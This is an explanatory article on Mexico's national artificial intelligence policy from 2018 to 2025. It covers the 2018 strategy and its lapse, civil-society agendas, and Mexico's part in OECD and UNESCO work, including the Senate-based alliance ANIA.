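# Mexico's national AI policy, 2018 to 2025

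## The 2018 strategy: who made it and what it contained

Mexico's national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) dates from March 2018, when President Enrique Peña Nieto's office announced a five-action plan called Estrategia IA-MX 2018. No other Latin American country had a national AI strategy at the time. Peña Nieto left office at the end of November 2018, and the next government did not continue the plan. By the end of 2025, Mexico had no AI strategy in force. It also had no general law on AI, meaning one that binds the federal, state and municipal governments and divides tasks among them.

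A Mexican president serves one six-year term, the sexenio, and can never run again. New presidents bring their own senior officials and plans, and have no obligation to continue existing programmes. Peña Nieto's sexenio had begun in December 2012, so the officials behind the 2018 strategy had about eight months left to carry it out.

A bill normally has to pass both chambers of Congress, the 500-member Chamber of Deputies and the 128-member Senate, before the president can publish it as law. A strategy is an executive plan that directs the work of ministries and federal agencies, and the president's office can announce it without a vote. It creates no duties for companies and no penalties, and it has no funding unless the budget provides some. A new president can end a strategy by ignoring it, without the vote in Congress needed to end a law.

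The National Digital Strategy office (Coordinación de la Estrategia Digital Nacional) was in charge of the AI strategy and ran federal digital policy from within the president's office. Most of its work concerned an older, much larger and similarly named plan, the National Digital Strategy, which covered areas including online public services and open data. In a September 2018 presentation, *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones*, Yolanda Martínez, then head of the office, reported 94% progress on that plan's 69 lines of action (Martinez 2018). AI shared a single slide with blockchain and a roadmap for industry.

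### The 2018 report

The strategy drew on a study, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and the Mexican organisation C Minds. Enrique Zapata, from the government side, and Constanza Gomez-Mont, the head of C Minds, led the wider effort and have since written its history. *Mexico* (Gomez-Mont and Zapata, 2020), their policy brief for CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, dates the decision to develop a strategy to 2017. In an article for the platform Apolitical, they explain that the government wanted to know which foreign approach to AI suited Mexico. In their view, Asian states were directing the technology themselves, North America was leaving it to companies and Europe was building rules, while Latin America had yet to choose.

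The UK government paid for the study through its Prosperity Fund, which supported economic development abroad. Accounts differ on who commissioned it. Zapata and Gomez-Mont name the British and Mexican governments, whereas García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, name the British Embassy in Mexico. These accounts could both be true if the embassy handled the contract and Mexican officials took part in the work. Tec de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* records a policy meeting between both consulting firms, the embassy and the Mexican government's National Digital Strategy office.

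The sources also differ on the number of experts. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report more than 80, while García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez report more than 60 interviews. The larger number may include people who contributed in some other way.

The consultants sorted their recommendations into five areas, with steps for the short, medium and long term. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, from a catalogue of national strategies at George Washington University, lists the main recommendations.

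| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Governance, government and public services | An AI steering group; an Office for AI to support the work across ministries |
| Research and development | A national AI research centre; reform of intellectual property law; a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data |
| Capacity, skills and education | Certified AI training for civil servants; computational thinking in schools; more master's and doctoral programmes |
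| Data infrastructure | Continued open data; datasets representative of Mexico; updated privacy law |
| Ethics and regulation | A Mexican AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks; a review of competition law to reflect the value of data |

The president's office could not have taken several of these steps on its own. Congress would have had to pass any changes to privacy, competition or intellectual property statutes, and a research centre would have needed a budget.

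The study's most quoted finding is that 19% of all jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, were potentially exposed to automation. These figures imply a total of about 52 million jobs, roughly everyone then working in Mexico, including informal workers. Exposure means that machines might be able to take over the work. The estimate is not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on wages, the price of the technology and employers' decisions. Accounts differ on the period the estimate covers. Zapata and Gomez-Mont, who were closer to the study than most who repeat the number, give 15 years.

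The strategy dates from March 2018, but the study it was supposedly based on often carries a later date. Malta Business Weekly, for instance, says the study appeared in June 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont, however, write that the study's assessment and recommendations were in place when the president's office launched the strategy. Most likely, officials had the findings by March and the full text came out in June. The word "towards" in the study's title also fits a document written before the strategy existed.

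### The five actions

The government announced its plan in a communiqué titled "Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018", which the lecture slides *Legislación de IA* cite at an address on the federal government's website. The fullest outside account of the plan is *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a regional review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and CAF. The review found no public text of the strategy to assess, and a later chapter, *Building key governance capacities*, adds that official websites no longer publicised it. Outside knowledge of the five actions therefore comes largely from Zapata and Gomez-Mont, whose policy brief is also among the sources for the OECD's summary. They had an interest in presenting the work well, but the two accounts list the same actions.

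The strategy's first action was to create an AI subcommission to set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate them across the federal administration. The government put it inside the Interministerial Commission for the Development of Electronic Government (CIDGE, by its Spanish initials), where ministries coordinated their digital services. Zapata and Gomez-Mont describe a body led by the president's office, with official seats for industry, civil society, academia and some local governments. Using an existing commission was quick because it required neither a statute nor a new agency. But the subcommission had no legal footing of its own, so a new government could let it lapse by not calling a meeting. It existed long enough to share responsibility for the impact guide of November 2018.

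**A survey of uses and needs.** The chamber of the telecommunications industry was to document how companies used AI and what they lacked, while the government was to identify good practice in its own agencies. Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention the survey but don't report any findings from it.

As its third action, the government committed to consulting the public on the study's medium- and long-term recommendations. According to the OECD, the consultation was run by IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil groups and public institutions formed in 2018. *Legislación de IA* lists a National AI Survey just after the coalition among Mexico's steps, and this appears to be the same consultation. The consultation produced results, but they went to a coalition that could not turn them into government policy.

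**A role abroad.** Mexican officials were to promote the country's leadership on AI at the OECD, the G20 and the D9, a group of digitally advanced governments. The National Digital Strategy office already had experience with this kind of work. It was running a panel on AI and blockchain in Geneva that same month, as the programme in ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018) shows. It also led a new working group on emerging technologies in a network of Latin American and Caribbean digital governments.

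The strategy's last action was to continue the work through the change of government by cooperating with "all interested stakeholders" towards an official national AI policy. Neither account names a body responsible for this. The wording shows that the planners saw the 2018 strategy as preparation for such a policy. None appeared before Peña Nieto left office.

The strategy was thin as a plan. Published accounts of it mention no budget, deadlines or measurable targets, and they name a responsible body for only some of the actions. Other strategies in the region had similar gaps. The OECD compared those of six other countries and found that only Colombia's had clear funding and a monitoring instrument, and that those of Brazil, Peru and Uruguay generally set no time frames. Mexico's plan differed in that Peña Nieto's government had only until November to fill in the missing details, whereas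 a government in mid-term could have done so as it went along.

### Why catalogues confuse the report with the strategy

Some catalogues have described the study as if it were the strategy, because both date from 2018, the study had five areas and the strategy had five actions, and only the study remained easy to find. DataGovHub's entry on Mexico's national strategy, for example, opens with the study's title and presents the consultants' recommendations as the strategy's content. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez are more careful in their text and call the study an early step in preparing a strategy, but their comparison of six countries still uses it as one of two Mexican strategy documents. The other is an agenda that IA2030Mx published in 2020. They merge the two into a single table and set it beside plans that the governments of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had issued as their own.

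None of the five actions committed the government to a national research centre, an Office for AI, an ethics council with quality marks or more doctoral programmes. These were only consultants' proposals. Anyone who mistakes them for the strategy will think Mexico's policy was far more ambitious than it was, and will then count them as broken promises. Some of the government's measures did overlap with the proposals. The subcommission resembles the steering group that the consultants wanted, and the guide for federal agencies directly followed up their call for ethical guidelines and codes of practice.

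### The principles and impact guide for federal agencies

In November 2018 the government published 14 principles for AI in the federal administration, together with a method for judging the effects of a particular system. Three bodies were responsible, according to the entry *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* in OECD's policy database: the National Digital Strategy office, the AI subcommission and the Ministry of Public Administration (Secretaría de la Función Pública), which oversees the federal civil service. The stated aims were to

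- monitor whether systems achieved the expected results,
- tell users how a system reached its decisions, and with what benefits and risks,
- build privacy controls and consent into the design,
- reduce discriminatory bias arising from the data, and
- allow people to dispute a decision.

OECD credits Mexico with being the first country in the region to set such a framework with a focus on the public sector.

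The method came from Canada, whose government was preparing a directive on automated decisions and a scored questionnaire to go with it. In the Mexican version, as OECD describes it, an agency began by answering questions about a planned system under five headings, or dimensions:

1. how it would use and manage data;
2. the process in which it would work;
3. how autonomous it would be, and what functions it would have;
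4. its impact on individuals, companies and society;
5. its impact on the government's own operations.

Each answer produced a score, which a multiplier then raised according to how many of six areas the matter affected: physical or mental impact, user experience, standards and regulations, objectives, operation, and reputation. Each dimension received a score, and the system received an overall impact level from 1 to 4. Each level had its own requirements. A system reached level 4 if two or more dimensions, including the socio-economic one, scored high or very high.

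Suppose a ministry plans to use software that ranks scholarship applicants and sends the top names straight to the payments office. The answers on autonomy would score high because no official reviews the ranking. The answers on social impact would also score high because a wrong ranking could make a student lose income. Such an error could also breach the scholarship's rules and damage the ministry's reputation, and a question that touches several areas counts for more than a question about, say, office workload. The software would be rated level 4 because two dimensions are high and one of them is socio-economic.

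Before launch, the ministry would have to register the software with the Digital Government Unit of the Ministry of Public Administration, describing its function, objectives and expected impact. It would also have to report to the unit on ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses, and set aside resources for research into the effects. During implementation, it would test the system every quarter for robustness, reliability and integrity. It would publish information about the training data and the model's design, and a plain description for users and the public. Afterwards, applicants would be entitled to a clear and timely explanation of how and why the software had reached its decision, including the variables and logic it used. The ministry would also publish figures on effectiveness and efficiency every six months.

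This list is demanding on paper. When the OECD did its review, only Uruguay had issued anything comparable in the region, and the Uruguayan model was a set of questions to help project managers discuss risk. Mexico's guide went further because the answers determined a level, which set specific duties.

It is unclear whether agencies had to follow the guide. OECD's summary uses the word "must" for the duties, but its policy database classes the guide as self-regulation, in the same group as codes of conduct. The level 4 duties, as OECD lists them, include no penalty for an agency that skips the questionnaire, no power for the Digital Government Unit to stop a system it considers dangerous, and no appeals procedure, even though the right to dispute a decision was among the guide's aims. An applicant turned down for the scholarship would get an explanation but could challenge the decision only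 through whatever remedies Mexican administrative law already offered. Canada's directive, by contrast, was mandatory for federal departments. It took effect in April 2019, and departments had until April 2020 to comply.

A guide like this depends on pressure from senior officials, who had little time to apply any. The guide came out in November 2018 and Peña Nieto's term ended on the 30th of that month, so within weeks the agencies meant to fill in the questionnaires answered to a new president. The database entry, last updated in September 2022, records no evaluation of the guide.

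## Why the strategy lapsed under López Obrador

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president on 1 December 2018, with a programme of austerity in government and more spending on the poor. No published account records a decision to cancel the AI strategy, but his officials did not take it up. The advisory council of the telecoms regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), reviewed the steps that the National Digital Strategy office had announced for its next plan and found none on AI policy (*Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, c. 2021). The council dates the announcement to 2018, which would mean that AI had dropped out of the office's plans within a month of the handover.

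The AI subcommission also seems to have disappeared. UNESCO's 2024 readiness assessment, *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*, does not include it among the federal authorities with some influence over AI. Another interministerial commission, on information technology and security, is responsible for coordinating AI within the executive.

### The 2019 consultation

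One part of the new government did work on AI. In March 2019 the communications undersecretariat of the Ministry of Communications and Transport (SCT) held a forum on telecoms policy with 210 guests (SCT, *Primer Foro de Políticas Públicas en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión*). It also organised a discussion of AI in telecoms and broadcasting, and published the conclusions in May. The ministry invited universities, companies, civil society and all three levels of government, according to *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper by nine Mexican specialists.

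The participants wanted a roadmap naming the actors, programmes and projects involved, which would have supplied much of the detail missing from the 2018 strategy. They also wanted an index of technological maturity with indicators and deadlines, investment in telecoms networks, rules on transparency and data governance, redress for people harmed by AI, and certification for those who followed ethical principles.

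In April 2020, after the pandemic began, López Obrador issued an austerity decree, *Decreto por el que se establecen las medidas de austeridad* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2020), which froze 75% of the budget available for general services and supplies. It postponed government action and spending outside 38 priority programmes, with special treatment for health and the armed forces, and abolished ten undersecretariats without naming them. In August the ministry announced that the communications undersecretariat would be abolished, according to the law firm Acedo Santamarina's *Changes in the SCT's organizational structure* (2020). In November the ministry delegated the undersecretariat's powers over communications to the undersecretary for transport.

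Ricaurte and colleagues write that nobody followed up the consultation after the office closed. One of them, Salma Jalife, had headed the office, so their favourable view of the consultation is partly her view of her own office's work. The closure only partly explains the lapse. The office had 15 months between publishing the conclusions and losing its place in the ministry, and Ricaurte and colleagues mention no roadmap from that period.

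### The National Digital Strategy 2021–2024

The government published its own digital plan in September 2021, almost three years into the term. The plan, *Acuerdo por el que se expide la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2021-2024* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2021), was binding on federal ministries and agencies. Six of its nine objectives concern the government's own technology, and the other three concern internet access and social programmes. The plan does not mention AI, and the closest reference is to the transparency of code and algorithms, among the values behind its principles.

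The government's first argument was that officials had wasted money, using the fashion for digitalisation as a pretext for opaque spending and replacing equipment and systems indiscriminately on the grounds that the old ones would soon be obsolete. The plan therefore called for standard purchasing rules, a central body to review technology projects and an inventory of what agencies already had.

Free software, which anyone may run, study, change and pass on, was partly a way to save money. The federal austerity law already gave it priority when agencies bought or leased computer systems. But the government also wanted independence from suppliers, who could otherwise impose their own conditions. It wanted agencies to share code and build systems with their own staff. It called these aims technological autonomy, and it used "technological sovereignty" to mean that Mexico alone should decide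 its digital policy. The government repeated these goals in the rules for federal information technology that it issued the same day.

The plan's other main aim was to extend internet coverage. Companies had little reason to build networks in remote villages and on the poor edges of cities, so the government intended to reach them through publicly owned fibre and a subsidiary of the state electricity company. It expected internet access to reduce poverty and bring these areas into the productive economy. The coverage programme, Internet para Todos, had also been one of the 38 priorities protected from the 2020 cuts. According to the official estimate that UNESCO cites, 78% of people aged six and over used the internet in 2022, leaving more than a fifth offline.

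This was a reasonable case for putting connections first, but a weak one for leaving AI out altogether. An agency that buys an AI system from a foreign company can end up with high costs, dependence on the supplier and code it cannot inspect, which were the problems the government said it wanted to solve. Flores (2025) argues in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* that austerity worked against independence because it kept Mexico a user of foreign technology when it should have been producing its own.

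### IA2030Mx and its 2020 Agenda

The work continued outside government in IA2030Mx, the coalition formed in 2018. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, it grew from about ten institutions to more than 110. Late in 2019, it began to draft recommendations for a national AI strategy. C Minds, which had worked on the 2018 report, chaired six working groups. Five covered mostly the same topics as that report, and the sixth dealt with Mexicans abroad. According to UNESCO, more than 400 people contributed. The coalition published the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de IA in September 2020.

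No ministry adopted it. Ricaurte and colleagues put this down to several weaknesses:

- The Agenda credited only one official with supporting it, the head of an economic intelligence unit in the Ministry of Economy, along with contributions from the foreign ministry.
- No public body had agreed at the start to lead the work and take responsibility for carrying it out.
- There was no action plan to say which institutions would do what, how they would obtain public money or who would monitor them.
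- Few human rights specialists took part, and few organisations representing the people most likely to suffer harm from AI.
- The British embassy provided funding, and several people questioned whether a national strategy paid for from abroad was legitimate.

The lack of a public body in charge was probably the most damaging of these. A ministry that wanted the Agenda could have added a timetable and a budget and consulted the people the coalition had left out, but the coalition could not do this for the government. The IFT advisory council similarly said in its recommendations that efforts by universities and business were insufficient without continuous, coordinated government action. British money was awkward for a government so concerned with outside interference, but Ricaurte and colleagues don't cite any official who rejected the Agenda because of it.

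The Agenda also appeared at an unlucky time, a month after the ministry announced it would close the communications undersecretariat, the only federal office known to have consulted on an AI roadmap.

### Why the OECD lists an active strategy

UNESCO found in 2024 that Mexico had no AI strategy in force, and Buenrostro Mercado, of the Mexican research centre INFOTEC, reported in an article accepted in January 2026 that it still had none. However, the OECD's policy database lists the *Mexican National AI Agenda* as a national AI strategy that started in 2018 and gives its status as "Active".

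The entry combines the coalition's Agenda, from which it takes its name and six themes, with the government's 2018 strategy, from which it takes its start date and five objectives. It lists IA2030Mx and the Ministry of Economy as the responsible organisations, although the ministry's known part in the Agenda was the support of one official. It lists ANIA, an alliance launched in the Senate in 2023, "and other actors" as implementers. The monitoring consists of progress reports by the coalition's own board. The entry gives a budget of €120,000 a year but no funding source.

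"Active" therefore fairly describes a coalition that was still promoting its proposals, but not government policy. The database also lists a *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, whose title identifies it as a proposal. Elsewhere, the OECD more precisely attributes the 2020 Agenda to the coalition alone. UNESCO was looking for a plan that the government was following, and its answer to that question is correct.

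### Competing explanations

Zapata and Gomez-Mont blame the change of government and write that much of the state's digital work halted "with a shift in policy priorities". They do not fault their own work. Ricaurte and colleagues put more weight on timing. They argue that a strategy launched at the end of a six-year presidential term had no chance of being carried out, and that a successor with a different political project would never build on it. Their other criticisms, of the lack of a public body, the narrow participation and the foreign funding, concern the 2020 Agenda.

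Comparing the three attempts at an AI policy helps to separate these causes.

| Attempt | Led by | Time left in the sexenio | Foreign money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | President's office | About 8 months | UK government, for the 2018 report | New government did not continue it |
| 2019 consultation | Communications ministry | More than 5 years | None reported | No policy followed; office closed |
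| 2020 Agenda | IA2030Mx | About 4 years | British embassy | No ministry adopted it |

A late launch can explain only the fate of the 2018 strategy, because the other two attempts had years to run and still failed. Foreign money and the lack of a ministry can't explain why the consultation failed, because a ministry ran it. But all three attempts needed support from López Obrador's government as a whole, and there is no sign that the president's office wanted an AI policy. The IFT, which did not answer to the president, did include promoting AI in its 2021–2025 plan, as UNESCO notes. Zapata and Gomez-Mont's explanation, though convenient for them, fits this record best.

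Timing still mattered, because in 2018 Peña Nieto's officials had too few months left in office to give the strategy a budget history or a group of agencies used to working with it. That made it easy to drop. But Ricaurte and colleagues go too far in saying that implementation was impossible, since the subcommission and the impact guide both date from those months.

Austerity is harder to separate from political priorities, because the government chose what to protect. UNESCO, using figures from the consultancy Social Intelligence Unit, reports that federal spending on digital equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. Programmable spending roughly covers public services and programmes, but not debt interest or the states' share of federal revenue. The share spent on digital equipment fell by almost a fifth, though the amount in pesos may have fallen less.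 The figures also do not show how much went on AI, which had no budget line of its own. A strategy document would have cost little to write, so lack of money better explains the closure of the communications office than the absence of AI from the 2021 plan.

### What the indexes measure

In the 2023 Latin American AI Index, produced by a group of institutions that includes UNESCO, Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for strategy, against a regional average of 35.41, and 2.78 for vision and institutions, against an average of 33.68. UNESCO attributes these results mainly to the lack of a current strategy and of ways for the public to take part. The scores therefore reflect the lack of a strategy and are not separate evidence of the harm this caused.

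The Government AI Readiness Index is quoted more often. Oxford Insights, the consultancy that co-wrote the 2018 report, produces it. The usual claim is that Mexico fell from 22nd place to 68th. In a blog post, the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, cites this as proof that other countries were "leapfrogging Mexico" and dates the higher rank to 2018. Slides from a 2025 forum, posted on the website of Secihti, the federal science ministry, repeat the claim of a 46-place drop.

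The higher rank is from 2017, when the index covered only the 35 members of the OECD, while the 2023 edition covered 193 countries. A country can fall dozens of places because more countries are ranked, without getting any worse. Mexico was ahead of 37% of the countries ranked in 2017 and 65% in 2023. This apparent improvement is also misleading, because most of the countries added were poorer than the OECD's members.

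Following the same countries over time gives a fairer comparison. In 2017 Mexico ranked above 13 of the original 35 countries, including Chile, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Turkey. UNESCO found that by 2023 all 13 had overtaken it, some by as much as 20 points. Mexico was then last of the 35, unless one of the 21 countries previously ahead of it had fallen behind. Mexico scored 50.37 out of 100, compared with 61.95 for Chile. Brazil, Colombia and Argentina, which were not in the 2017 ranking, also scored higher than Mexico.

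The lapse of the strategy explains only part of Mexico's decline in the index. Strategic vision counts towards the government pillar, along with regulation and the state's digital skills, and Mexico scored 43.08 on that pillar. It scored lower on technology, at 39.55. The strategy also did not contribute to Mexico's 22nd place in 2017, because that ranking came out before the strategy existed.

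## Mexico at the OECD and UNESCO, and the alliance formed in the Senate

Mexico's 2018 AI strategy made work in international bodies one of its five actions, and Mexico continued this work after the strategy lapsed. The telecoms regulator and the foreign ministry did much of it, each for its own reasons.

### The OECD AI Principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital economy policy decided to bring experts together to work on principles for AI. The group first met in Paris that September. The OECD invited the IFT, the telecoms regulator, which sent its commissioner Javier Juárez Mojica. Juárez Mojica (2018), in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica, respecto a su participación*, told his fellow commissioners which points he had pressed:

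- The principle on inclusive growth should deal openly with job losses, and with the risk that a few owners of the technology would keep most of its benefits.
- Workers should receive training in new skills, so that they could find another place in the digital economy.
- AI systems should be open to audit, but the principles should settle who may look inside them and under what conditions, since algorithms can be intellectual property. Without such limits, he feared, audits would hold back innovation.
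- The passage on access to data should cover connected devices and smart cities, which would produce much of the data that AI needs.

He added that most of his points found support among other members.

The OECD AI Principles, adopted in May 2019, consist of five principles for the people and organisations that develop and operate AI, and five recommendations to governments. Of Juárez Mojica's points, the one about training has the clearest counterpart, a recommendation that governments help workers through the transition with training throughout their careers and support for those who lose their jobs. The Principles also include reducing inequality among the aims of AI, but give no method for sharing the gains. Developers should keep datasets and decisions traceable, and people harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it, but the Principles don't specify who may inspect an algorithm,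 so his question about audits remained open. These parallels don't prove that Mexico shaped the text, because by his own account other members shared most of his concerns.

Mexico's later trade agreement with the United States and Canada partly settled the question of audits. UNESCO notes that the agreement's digital trade chapter limits governments' power to demand proprietary source code and algorithms. Regulators and courts can still require them for a specific investigation.

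Adherence to the Principles commits Mexico politically but not legally. The OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow its recommendations and monitors their progress, but it cannot penalise them. Under the five recommendations, governments should invest in research, develop the digital infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their policies and rules, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. None requires a national AI strategy, so Mexico could let its own lapse without breaching them.

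### The UN resolution and GPAI

In June 2018 Mexico and Japan led a UN forum on science, technology and development. According to UNESCO, the Mexican delegation put forward what became General Assembly resolution 73/17, a non-binding text that urges countries only to keep examining the effects of rapid technological change, including AI. UNESCO bases its account of this period on Zapata and Gomez-Mont's article for Apolitical, so it is not independent confirmation that Mexico played a leading role.

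Mexico's longest commitment was to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental expert body that it joined at its launch in June 2020, under López Obrador. The foreign ministry nominated Mexican specialists for two terms, 2020 to 2022 and 2022 to 2024. They sat on GPAI's four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In 2023 the ministry also hosted regional consultations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then under negotiation.

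Several of these specialists co-wrote the August 2024 policy paper by Ricaurte and colleagues. They thanked the foreign ministry for its support and thought Mexico had gained useful models from its work abroad, but found that the country still had no instrument for putting them into practice. The ministry could send experts to GPAI, but no other part of the federal government was preparing an AI policy that could use what they learned.

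Mexico may also have been less active abroad than this list suggests. The Latin American AI Index's *México* (indicelatam.cl, 2024) attributes a 25-point fall in the country's score under governance to new indicators of participation in multilateral bodies.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the readiness assessment

Mexico approved UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, along with the organisation's other member states. The Recommendation is not binding, but it is broader than the OECD Principles. Its ten principles, which include privacy, transparency and human oversight, are based on human rights, dignity and sustainability. It also sets out what governments should do in areas such as data, education, health, gender and the environment, and states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance.

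UNESCO developed its readiness assessment methodology (RAM) to find out how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. Reviewers look for gaps in five areas, or dimensions, and UNESCO adapts its support to what they find. Each assessment covers one country and does not rank it against others.

| Dimension | What reviewers examine | Example from Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI policy, privacy, access to information, due process, online safety, cybersecurity, public-sector capacity | No AI strategy and no AI regulator |
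| Sociocultural | Inclusion, public trust, sustainability, health, culture | 68 recognised Indigenous languages, with very little presence online |
| Scientific and educational | Research, innovation, education | Women made up 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023 |
| Economic | Labour markets, business purchases, investment, production | US$266 million of venture capital for AI in 2022 |
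| Technical and infrastructure | Connectivity, standards, computing power, official statistics | Fixed broadband at about half the average OECD speed |

The results were better for patents. UNESCO noted in a press release distributed by Public (2024) that Mexico and Brazil together accounted for 95% of the AI patents in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Senator Alejandra Lagunes launched the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA) in the Senate in April 2023. ANIA approached UNESCO in June to request an assessment of Mexico and announced the work at a Senate event on 2 August, as Vocero reported. More than 250 people and organisations contributed. After an open call, legislators, federal and state officials, regulators, academics, companies and civil society groups met in 18 working groups. A team from the Mexican research centre Centro-i, led by Elena Estavillo, applied the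 methodology. UNESCO published the assessment in 2024, the last year of López Obrador's term.

#### Findings on law and institutions

UNESCO found that several Mexican laws already applied to AI without mentioning it. The constitution and a federal statute prohibited discrimination, and separate data protection laws covered companies and public bodies. People could also use the transparency law to ask a public agency about the purpose, training data and results of an AI system, although the agency could withhold some information for reasons such as national security.

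These protections were weaker in practice. People seeking compensation for misuse of their data had to prove the misuse themselves, which discouraged claims. Consent could be tacit, and no specific rule ensured that people understood what they were agreeing to or had a real alternative. In a 2022 review, INAI, the authority for transparency and data protection, found that only about 30% of the public bodies it studied met their transparency obligations.

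The president's digital office, an interministerial commission, the IFT and INAI could each influence AI policy, but none was in charge of it. UNESCO regarded the independence of the IFT and INAI as a strength to build on, but Mexico later abolished both bodies.

#### The four recommendations

UNESCO grouped 24 main recommendations into four steps, to be taken in this order:

1. Map the AI ecosystem, including how the people and organisations in it affect one another.
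2. Put together a legal framework. The government should first identify which existing rules apply to AI, then adapt them and create new ones only where necessary. It should regulate according to risk and consider banning some systems, as the European Union did.
3. Design the institutions. The options included a new autonomous body, an existing one such as the IFT, and a coordinating office within the executive. The government should compare their costs and benefits before choosing.
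4. Issue a national AI strategy as part of the National Development Plan, covering cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and work, and infrastructure.

The work began with a map because people with different interests and views of the problem were proposing legal changes that could have unintended effects. UNESCO warned that adding the words "artificial intelligence" to existing laws would not necessarily improve them.

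The sequence was sensible but hard to carry out. Each new government publishes its National Development Plan near the start of its term, so the next government would have had only months for the first three steps. UNESCO also called for a strategy to be created immediately, which is hard to reconcile with putting it last. The final step contained 17 of the 24 recommendations, so a government that stopped after the first three steps would have missed most of the practical measures.

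### ANIA and its Agenda for 2024–2030

Lagunes, a senator for the Green Party, had headed the National Digital Strategy office earlier in Peña Nieto's term. She brought companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups into ANIA to study AI and influence policy and regulation. The alliance organised its work under six themes:

- public policy and rights
- education and labour markets
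- cybersecurity and risk management
- gender, inclusion and social responsibility
- infrastructure and data
- innovation and industry

In the discussion group on innovation and industry, José Luis Hernández, founder of the White Box Project, said it was difficult to start an AI company in Mexico. According to Vocero, he said that notaries did not understand what he wanted, the finance ministry had no category for such a business, and the economy ministry did not know where it belonged. An official from INAI wanted to reform the data protection law that covered companies.

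When Lagunes presented the groups' conclusions, she proposed basing regulation on ethics, human rights and innovation, according to Vocero. Ethics covered responsibility for AI systems, reliable data, transparent algorithms and human supervision. Human rights included privacy, equal access, the preservation of Indigenous languages and "neurorights", which protect people's brain activity and mental privacy. To support innovation, she wanted a budget and a place for AI in the National Development Plan.

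According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the OECD's policy database, ANIA collaborated with UNESCO to turn this work into a proposed National AI Agenda for 2024–2030. Galicia Abogados' *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (2024) records that ANIA presented the Agenda in the Senate on 15 May 2024. INAI's commissioners led the presentation, and Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credited the document to INAI.

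The Agenda contains eight policy recommendations with 56 actions, plus 29 recommendations on regulation, 14 on governance and three on indicators of progress, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025). Technical subgroups worked on neurorights, cybersecurity and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. *Por un marco regulatorio ético de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) says the Agenda proposes a national digital agency and an ethics committee, but it is an unsigned set of slides, which is weak evidence.

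*ANIA Mexico Use Case* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), the alliance's own review of its work, presents ANIA as a model for other Latin American countries and reports that its AcademIA programme trained more than 3,000 people. Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda produced the review in partnership with Microsoft, whose head of government affairs in Mexico had spoken in the innovation group. It also identifies low participation by the federal government and changes of administration as obstacles, and therefore recommends making ANIA a permanent advisory body. IA2030Mx had also lacked government backing in 2020.

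#### Who took part

Ricaurte and colleagues found that ANIA's discussions had usefully identified each sector's priorities, but thought it was too early to judge their effect on policy. Their main criticism was that the groups at greatest risk of discrimination had no representation, although industry, universities, senators and some civil society organisations took part. Elsewhere in the paper, they listed Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, migrants and platform workers among those missing from the national debate on AI.

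Neither ANIA's open call for participants nor its working group on gender, inclusion and social responsibility fully answers the criticism. An open call favours organisations with the staff and time to respond, and experts can discuss inclusion without the people concerned taking part. Ricaurte and colleagues wanted those people and their organisations in every group, including the ones on infrastructure and industry.

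### What the Sheinbaum government took up

Several groups had offered advice on AI by the time Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024. In March of that year, the think tank Centro México Digital brought together 80 experts and decision-makers to draw up ten principles. ANIA's Agenda followed in May, UNESCO's assessment in July, and the paper by Ricaurte and colleagues in August.

The clearest uses of UNESCO's work were outside the federal government. The state of Guanajuato drew up a roadmap with UNESCO and the consultancy PIT Policy Lab to apply the Recommendation in government, universities and companies, according to the OECD database entry *Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética*. With Microsoft's support, UNESCO and the industry chamber CANIETI also worked on a "Mexico Model" of responsible AI for companies. More than 150 entrepreneurs and professionals attended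 the training, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and CANIETI promote responsible AI adoption in Mexico*.

The new federal government created the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT). If the unsigned slides are right, this resembles one of ANIA's proposals. But the OECD database page for the *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* describes the agency's main aims as putting government procedures online, saving money and achieving technological autonomy. Those aims are closer to López Obrador's 2021 digital plan than to an AI agenda.

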